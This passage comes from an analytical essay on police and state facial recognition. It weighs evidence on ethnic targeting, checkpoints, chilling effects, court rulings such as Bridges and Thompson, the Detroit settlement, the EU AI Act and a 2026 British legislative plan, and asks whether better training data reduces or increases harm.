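The administration denies that it has a database of protesters, although federal agents have told observers that their pictures would go into a database of "domestic terrorists". Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told NPR that officials were "playing semantics". His point holds whatever the officials intend, because a department that keeps the photographs and can search them does not need a separate list when it can produce one on request.

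### Software that looks for Uyghurs

Chinese police have used face recognition to search for members of an entire ethnic group, the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) mentions in passing that the state watches Uyghurs this way and that developers have built tools specifically to identify them. Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times (*One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, 2019) that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, ran software that checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghur. He also reported that one company, CloudWalk, advertised a system that would alert police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

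*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the surveillance research firm IPVM, describes a Huawei report in which Megvii's software passed a test of its "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in practice.

Judging ethnicity from a face is facial analysis, not face recognition, but police can use them together. The first picks Uyghurs out of a crowd, and the second establishes which Uyghur each of them is. An invented example shows whom accuracy helps. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 100 of them are Uyghur:

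| Software | Uyghurs flagged | Other people flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 70% of Uyghurs, wrongly flags 1% of others | 70 | 999 | 7% |
| Finds 95% of Uyghurs, wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 95 | 100 | 49% |

An auditor would record a great improvement, and the 899 other people whom police no longer bother would also see one. But police now track 25 more Uyghurs and have more reason to act on each alert. To build the improved version, a developer would need many photographs labelled as Uyghur, which a campaign for inclusion would ask for in a different setting.

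These accounts are the clearest support for the strong claim that better data can increase harm. But they concern software built to single out a group, and none of them traces the training faces to a dataset collected for fairness. Inaccurate software would not have fully protected Uyghurs, because police in China can also check identity cards and stop people at checkpoints.

### Checkpoints in Hebron

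Palestinians in the West Bank city of Hebron can also be harmed when facial recognition fails to recognise them. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes an Israeli military system called Red Wolf, which scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints and compares them with a database. If the system does not recognise someone, soldiers may refuse to let them through, even if they are going home, and the system adds their face to the database without their consent.

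Better recognition would therefore spare some residents from being turned back, but it would also make the checkpoints easier to run and give the military a more complete record of where residents go. According to testimony that Amnesty cites, soldiers had to train Red Wolf until it could recognise residents on its own.

Amnesty concluded that the database held only Palestinians, and Israeli settlers in the city do not go through the same scans. The usual measure of fairness compares error rates between groups, so it does not apply to a system that searches only one. Amnesty relied largely on residents and former soldiers because the Israeli military does not discuss its capabilities. The military has said that it carries out necessary security operations and tries to limit the disruption to Palestinians' daily lives.

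### People who stay away

Surveillance can also affect people whom no camera records. They may avoid a protest, a clinic or a mosque because somebody might be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. Privacy experts told NPR that face scans by local police could have this effect on people who want to protest or observe ICE, which is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured result.

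The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advised the mayor, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners about live facial recognition for its *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition* (2019). Among people aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police were using it. What people say about a hypothetical event can differ a lot from what they do. The question also doesn't distinguish people who fear a correct match from those who fear a false one, and better training data would reassure only the second group.

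Jonathon Penney measured behaviour instead in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He counted monthly visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about US internet surveillance. Visits had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the leaks and then kept falling. This is stronger evidence that people avoid lawful activity when they think the state is watching. Still, other news could have changed what people wanted to read, and someone who hesitates to click on an article at home might not change their behaviour around a camera.

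Minneapolis shows how hard it is to isolate the effects of face recognition. Gurmu and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that residents sheltered at home for weeks during Operation Metro Surge, and a city estimate that the campaign cost the community and city government $700 million. But Human Rights Watch attributed the fear to officers' excessive and unpredictable use of force, and the city also estimated 4,000 arrests. Many people would presumably have stayed indoors even if the officers had carried no phones.

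A police force could produce much better evidence on whether camera vans keep people away. It could park a van in a busy street on randomly chosen days, with its usual signs, and count the people who pass on days with and without the van. If fewer people passed on van days, the force could also ask people in nearby streets whether they had changed their route, and why. These interviews would matter as much as the count, because some of those who turned back might be wanted by the police.

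### Papers that lead to surveillance patents

Critics of surveillance itself often suspect that computer vision research serves it, whatever the researchers intend. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tested this in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025). According to Nature Asia's summary, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

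The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most. In a random sample of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Papers tended to obscure this, for example by referring to people as "objects".

These figures are good evidence that the field is largely about people, but weaker evidence of how much surveillance results. Extracting data about humans includes a wide range of work, such as detecting pedestrians for driverless cars, and a company can patent an idea and never sell it. Part of the fivefold rise may also reflect the growth of the conference, since it measures the number of papers rather than their share of the conference's total.

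Other omissions could mean that the true connection is stronger than it appears. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the research literature leaves out classified work and companies' unpublished work. These probably include much of the research that police and armies pay for.

The study is only indirectly relevant to training data because it does not examine research on bias separately. A surveillance patent can cite a method that helps a network tell Black women apart as easily as any other method. To test whether this happens, researchers could count the surveillance patents that cite papers on reducing bias in face recognition and compare that with the count for recognition papers that do not mention bias.

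### Wanted people and missing children

Correct matches also do a great deal of good. Besides the missing children in New Delhi and the arrests in New York, the Federation of American Scientists lists several examples:

- The Metropolitan Police report 100 arrests from face recognition with mounted cameras, including that of a suspected kidnapper.
- The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, has used a tool called Spotlight, which includes face recognition, to identify child victims of sex trafficking.
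- The FBI worked with the same charity in 2023 to identify or arrest 68 suspected traffickers.
- Aid efforts have used face recognition to identify refugee children separated from their families.

The evidence behind these figures is uneven. The Federation says only that the charity uses face recognition, not that the technology identified any of the 68 suspects. Children who were identified may not have returned home. The arrest figures come from the police, and arrests do not always lead to convictions.

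These counts also lack a comparison with what would have happened without facial recognition. Some of the people arrested in London would have been caught in other ways, perhaps within days. The benefit of the city's live cameras is the number of arrests that would not otherwise have happened, and nobody has published how many of the 962 fit that description. The study of 268 American cities is stronger evidence because it compared places. It found a relative fall in violent crime, though it could not rule out other causes.

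The evidence for the size of the benefit is weak, but that is no reason to doubt that the benefit exists. If police find even one trafficked child because of a match, that matters enormously, and missing the match would have been a disaster for that child. NIST found higher false positive rates for children than for middle-aged adults, so investigators searching for children have to look through more incorrect matches. Adding more photographs of children to training sets might well help investigators, although collecting those photographs raises a problem of consent.

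Accuracy helps police find a missing child for the same reason it helps them follow a protester, so no training set can provide one ability without the other. But the gallery and the permission to search can differ. For example, a charity that compares pictures of suspected victims with pictures of missing children does not need to scan everyone who walks down a street.

### Who holds the power to search

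According to the Federation of American Scientists, about 131 million Americans use face recognition every day for tasks such as unlocking phones or opening banking apps. Mobile Fortify performs a similar calculation but fails Lyons's test, because the person in front of the camera cannot refuse. If the scan did lead to Cleland losing Global Entry, the harm came from an agency with the power to take it away.

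The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) found that the federal housing department pays for face recognition through grants to local housing authorities but does not track its use. The commission worried that misidentification could affect tenants' access to their homes or lead to eviction. Better data would reduce that risk, but even if the cameras worked perfectly, a housing authority could use them to see who visits whom and how late they stay. This risk comes from the authority's control of the cameras, since a tenant would have little to fear from a camera she controlled on her own front door. The commission lists covert surveillance as a concern separate from accuracy.

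One useful test is to imagine the same search power controlled by someone whom the people under surveillance trust. If Uyghurs could decide who ran the cameras in their neighbourhoods, software that looks for Uyghurs would probably disappear, because its only use there is to single them out. Much of the harm to protesters would also disappear if an independent body had to approve each search and allowed only searches for people suspected of violence.

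During the 2020 debate over police use of facial recognition, Nora Mbagathi, a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, argued that a ban would leave other harms in place. Her essay, *Will Banning Facial Recognition Solve Our Surveillance Problems?*, is about central identity systems, which governments usually introduce to make services easier to reach. India created a digital identity number called Aadhaar for dealings with the state. In the state of Assam, a separate register of citizens then put about two million people at risk of losing their citizenship. It later emerged that the authorities would link the two databases to track suspected foreigners and restrict their access to services. Officials could do that with a number and a fingerprint, without facial recognition.

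Kenya's planned identity system carried the opposite risk. Mbagathi warned that it would exclude millions of people who already struggled to get documents because of their ethnicity. The remedy for them is a place on the register, which does not depend on the make-up of a training set. Idemia sold Kenya the equipment to collect the data, and its software later had small error gaps in the British laboratory's test, but even-handed software would not have helped anyone get a birth certificate.

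Stored photographs are a risk under any government because the people who collect them do not control who searches them later. A picture an officer took with Mobile Fortify in June 2026 can stay on file until June 2041. The winners of the next four presidential elections will be able to decide what to do with it, and they will probably have much better software than the officer had.

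## What the public, courts and lawmakers object to

Whether officials in 2041 can search photographs stored today depends on the law, and what the law should require depends on what is wrong with face recognition. Lawmakers can make police and developers test the software if the problem is errors, but if the problem is the searching itself, they have to restrict who may search or forbid searches.

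### What 3,920 people told the Home Office

In January 2025 the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. According to *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Respondents also picked their concerns from a list, which included:

| Concern | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Misuse or hacking | 68% |
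| False identification of suspects | 49% |
| Lack of control over what data police collect | 46% |
| Bias | 20% |
| Unreliable or inaccurate technology | 19% |

The most common concern was misuse or hacking, which is unrelated to training data. About half of respondents picked false identification, which better data can reduce. Only a fifth picked bias, the concern that representative training data addresses most directly.

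The low figure for bias may partly reflect the date, because the Home Office ran the survey eleven months before it published the National Physical Laboratory's evidence of racial gaps in retrospective searches. When Opinium polled Londoners in 2026, half saw a risk of racial bias and two thirds worried that errors could lead to arrests of innocent people (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Face Int, which sells face verification, paid for that poll. The two polls covered different places and may have worded their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that opinion changed.

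In a survey by the ICO, the strongest predictors of discomfort with facial recognition were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police relying on the software too much. Of the respondents, 49% believed the technology may work less well for some groups. People who thought it was accurate were more comfortable with it, so errors matter to the public, but apparently less than what police do with the software.

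In the Home Office survey, support also varied with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Developers can do little about that gap, although fewer wrongful stops might narrow it slightly.

White respondents were more likely than others to support police use, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say that police should never use live cameras to find suspects, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say that officers should never scan faces with phones. The sample included only 207 Black people, so a percentage for that group could be off by about seven points. Differences in age or trust might also explain part of the pattern.

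It is unclear from these answers whether Black respondents objected to errors or to being watched. The Home Office could find out by telling a random half of a new sample that the software is equally accurate for every group. If opposition among Black respondents were much lower in that half than in the other, better data would address much of their objection.

Most respondents attached conditions to their support, mainly about how the cameras are used. While 81% accepted live cameras at airports and 64% at protests, only 38% accepted them around places of worship and 37% on residential streets. In high-crime areas, 79% thought the cameras always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in low-crime areas. Concentrating cameras in high-crime areas could make unequal scanning worse, because police would scan people there far more often than people elsewhere.

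Few people objected to every use. Of the 8% who first said police should never use live cameras to find suspects, more than half accepted them for murder cases when asked about specific crimes. Only 30% of that group still rejected them for every offence.

The Home Office also asked whether people would enter an area where police were using live cameras. About two thirds said the cameras would make no difference, 8% would be more willing to go, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4% would stay away altogether. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid it. If the 4% did as they said, 400 of every 10,000 potential visitors would stay away. At the error rate the Metropolitan Police reports, a crowd of 10,000 has about a 1 in 30 chance of producing a false alert. People often don't do what they say in surveys, and avoiding a street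 is usually less serious than a wrongful stop. But even if only one in a hundred of those 400 stayed away, that would be four people, far more than the software would wrongly flag.

### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its live cameras scanned him twice, once at a protest. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The judges found that the force had no clear criteria for whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras. They also found that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. According to the Law Gazette, the force had not done enough to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias.

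The judges did not find that the software was biased. The force could not tell whether it was, because it had no access to the manufacturer's information and had not tested the software properly, as Megan Goulding of the civil liberties group Liberty explains in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (Goulding, 2021). She stresses that a public body has to look for evidence to meet the equality duty and cannot just point to a lack of it. Bridges also argued that scanning him had been disproportionate, but he lost on that point. The court objected to the failure to check for bias and to loose rules, but not to live facial recognition itself.

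The ruling had some effect. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the live software that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police use, and found no statistically significant differences between groups at the forces' settings. Retrospective searches got far less attention, although the equality duty covers them too. The laboratory's first findings on retrospective search software came more than three years after the ruling. Police chiefs adopted a stricter threshold in response, but soon abandoned it. A duty to look for bias therefore seems of limited use without a duty to act on the results. In August 2026 the ICO was still telling forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

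### A man mistaken for his brother

In February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. More representative training data would probably not have helped much, because any software can mistake one brother for another.

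Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live cameras, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The September 2024 policy allows cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. Officers must also weigh the effect of each deployment on people's rights, including the risk of deterring protesters. The judges held that these rules fixed the faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales.

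The court had to decide only whether the rules on live facial recognition were clear. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle, that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the equality duty. Because the case was about clarity, the judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this framing left significant questions unanswered.

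Race was one of them. The judges called the risk of discrimination "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, so their ruling is poor evidence that the force chooses its locations fairly. A clear policy also does not keep surveillance small, since the force used its cameras ten times as often in 2025 as in 2023. Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

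### Detroit's rules for arrests

Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit ended in June 2024 with a settlement that regulates what police do after a facial recognition search. They may not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they also need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold the line-up.

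This rule addresses the way line-ups repeat the software's mistakes. It would have required police in Jacksonville Beach to have other evidence against Robert Dillon before they showed his picture to the restaurant's manager, and they had none.

The settlement also requires Detroit police to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and to tell prosecutors if the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU (2024). Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Such a rule would have helped defendants like Willie Allen Lynch, who could not get the records he needed in Florida.

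A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, until 2028, and that may matter as much as the rules themselves. After Williams's arrest in 2020, Detroit's police wrote a policy that included three independent sign-offs, but they still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. All three known wrongful arrests in Detroit came before the settlement. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the settlement works, because such cases often take a year or more to become public.

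British police work under guidance instead of a court order of this kind. POST reports that retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Liberty has told a UK Parliament committee that men from ethnic minorities were allegedly wrongfully arrested after false matches.

### Tests, limits and bans

Lawmakers can require tests, limit use or ban it. Rules like Detroit's are a kind of limit, but they apply only after a search. The table shows how each approach would affect the four harms if police obeyed it:

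| Approach | Wrong matches | Unequal searching | Accurate surveillance | Faces taken for datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for accuracy and bias | Fewer | No change | No change | No change, or more demand for faces |
| Rules on arrests after a match | As many, but fewer lead to arrest | No change | No change | No change |
| Limits on when police may search | Fewer, because police search less | Depends on the limits | Less | Usually no change |
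| Bans on police use | None | None | None | No change |

Accuracy rules do not address the scanning of everyone who walks past, as a trial at London railway stations shows. British Transport Police began scanning passengers in February 2026 and set a high threshold to reduce misidentification. After six months, no alert had led to a confirmed match with anyone on the force's list, Jaffer reports. The force says it immediately deletes the images of people who do not match.

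The European Union's AI Act combines tests with limits on use. Since February 2025 it has largely prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places. They may still use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a country must pass its own law before its police can rely on the exceptions. Checking shoppers against a long general watchlist from a van, as police do in London, would not normally qualify.

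The Act is much looser about retrospective searches. It requires a judge or other authority to approve some of them, but exempts searches that use evidence of a crime to first identify a suspect, which is the usual reason to search with a CCTV still. For software that identifies people at a distance, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", which makes the common remedy a legal duty. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

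The Act also bans indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases. This protects people from ending up in a gallery like Clearview's, but it does little for people whose faces go into training sets, because the Commission's guidelines exempt collections that developers use only to train or test software without identifying anyone.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, but the Act's prohibition on live use might not apply when police search photographs after a march, even though the people identified would be affected in much the same way.

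In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own police from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Portland in Oregon and others also adopted bans. A city ban covers correct matches as well as false ones, but it does not bind federal officers, who can still use Mobile Fortify there. It can also leave the cameras and stored footage in place, as Keyes warned.

Some police have evaded the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it for violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 the Post reported that the city's officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, apparently against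 local rules.

The San Francisco and Austin figures can also support the bans. Eighteen known searches over several years is far fewer than the 8,000 a month that police run through Florida's FACES system. Officers may have hidden others, but the bans probably prevented far more searches than officers arranged elsewhere.

Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, proposes graduated approval instead. Police would need independent permission for the live deployments that need the most scrutiny, and searches of databases built for other purposes would have their own tiers of approval. According to POST, British police have already searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. Independent approval could reduce unequal searching, provided the approver sees figures on whom police search for and where.

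### The British plan of November 2026

No British statute deals specifically with police use of face recognition. On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would write one, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The plan would:

- require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender or race;
- require police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that police use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area;
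- create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology;
- set legal codes of practice for police and for businesses such as shops.

The government considered its survey of 3,920 people and held discussions with under-represented groups. It also received 1,261 online responses and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

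The testing rule could reduce wrong matches, but its value depends on the threshold used in the test. With a program like Cognitec's, a police force could pass a bias test at a strict threshold and then choose a looser one to get more leads. The law should therefore require tests at the threshold police use, and new tests whenever they lower it.

The Home Office says forces can start adopting its new retrospective algorithm in 2027 and describes it as "without bias". That claim is slightly stronger than the laboratory's results support, but the new algorithm is still likely to be a great improvement on the old one.

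The rule on wanted people may restrict very little. In a year of London deployments, the cameras produced about one correct alert for every 1,450 faces. At that rate, scanning 10,000 people would produce about seven correct alerts, so officers could nearly always say that wanted people might be present. A tighter rule would require evidence about a particular person, as one part of the Metropolitan Police's policy already does.

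The government's own examples show how often a correct match leads to no arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 stops may have deterred some offences, but if the matches were correct, better software would not have prevented those stops. The Home Office also credits fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in about six months and notes that crime there fell by 10.5% on the previous year. It is hard to know how much of that fall the cameras caused without figures for similar places that had no cameras.

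William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he described live facial recognition as intrusive and in direct conflict with rights to privacy, expression, movement and assembly, and he did not limit this criticism to cases where the technology makes errors. In his view, the safeguards must cover how the technology is used as well as how accurate it is.

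Webster also noted that the government has not explained how police should judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, who will decide whether each technology is acceptable, or whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He wants the watchdog to have the power to audit and inspect forces. That power could matter more than court injunctions, because the ICO learned so late of the bias in retrospective searches.

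The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster replied. Neither the announcement nor his statement mentions where developers get their training photographs. Under the plan as announced, a company could pass the bias test with software it had trained on millions of scraped faces.
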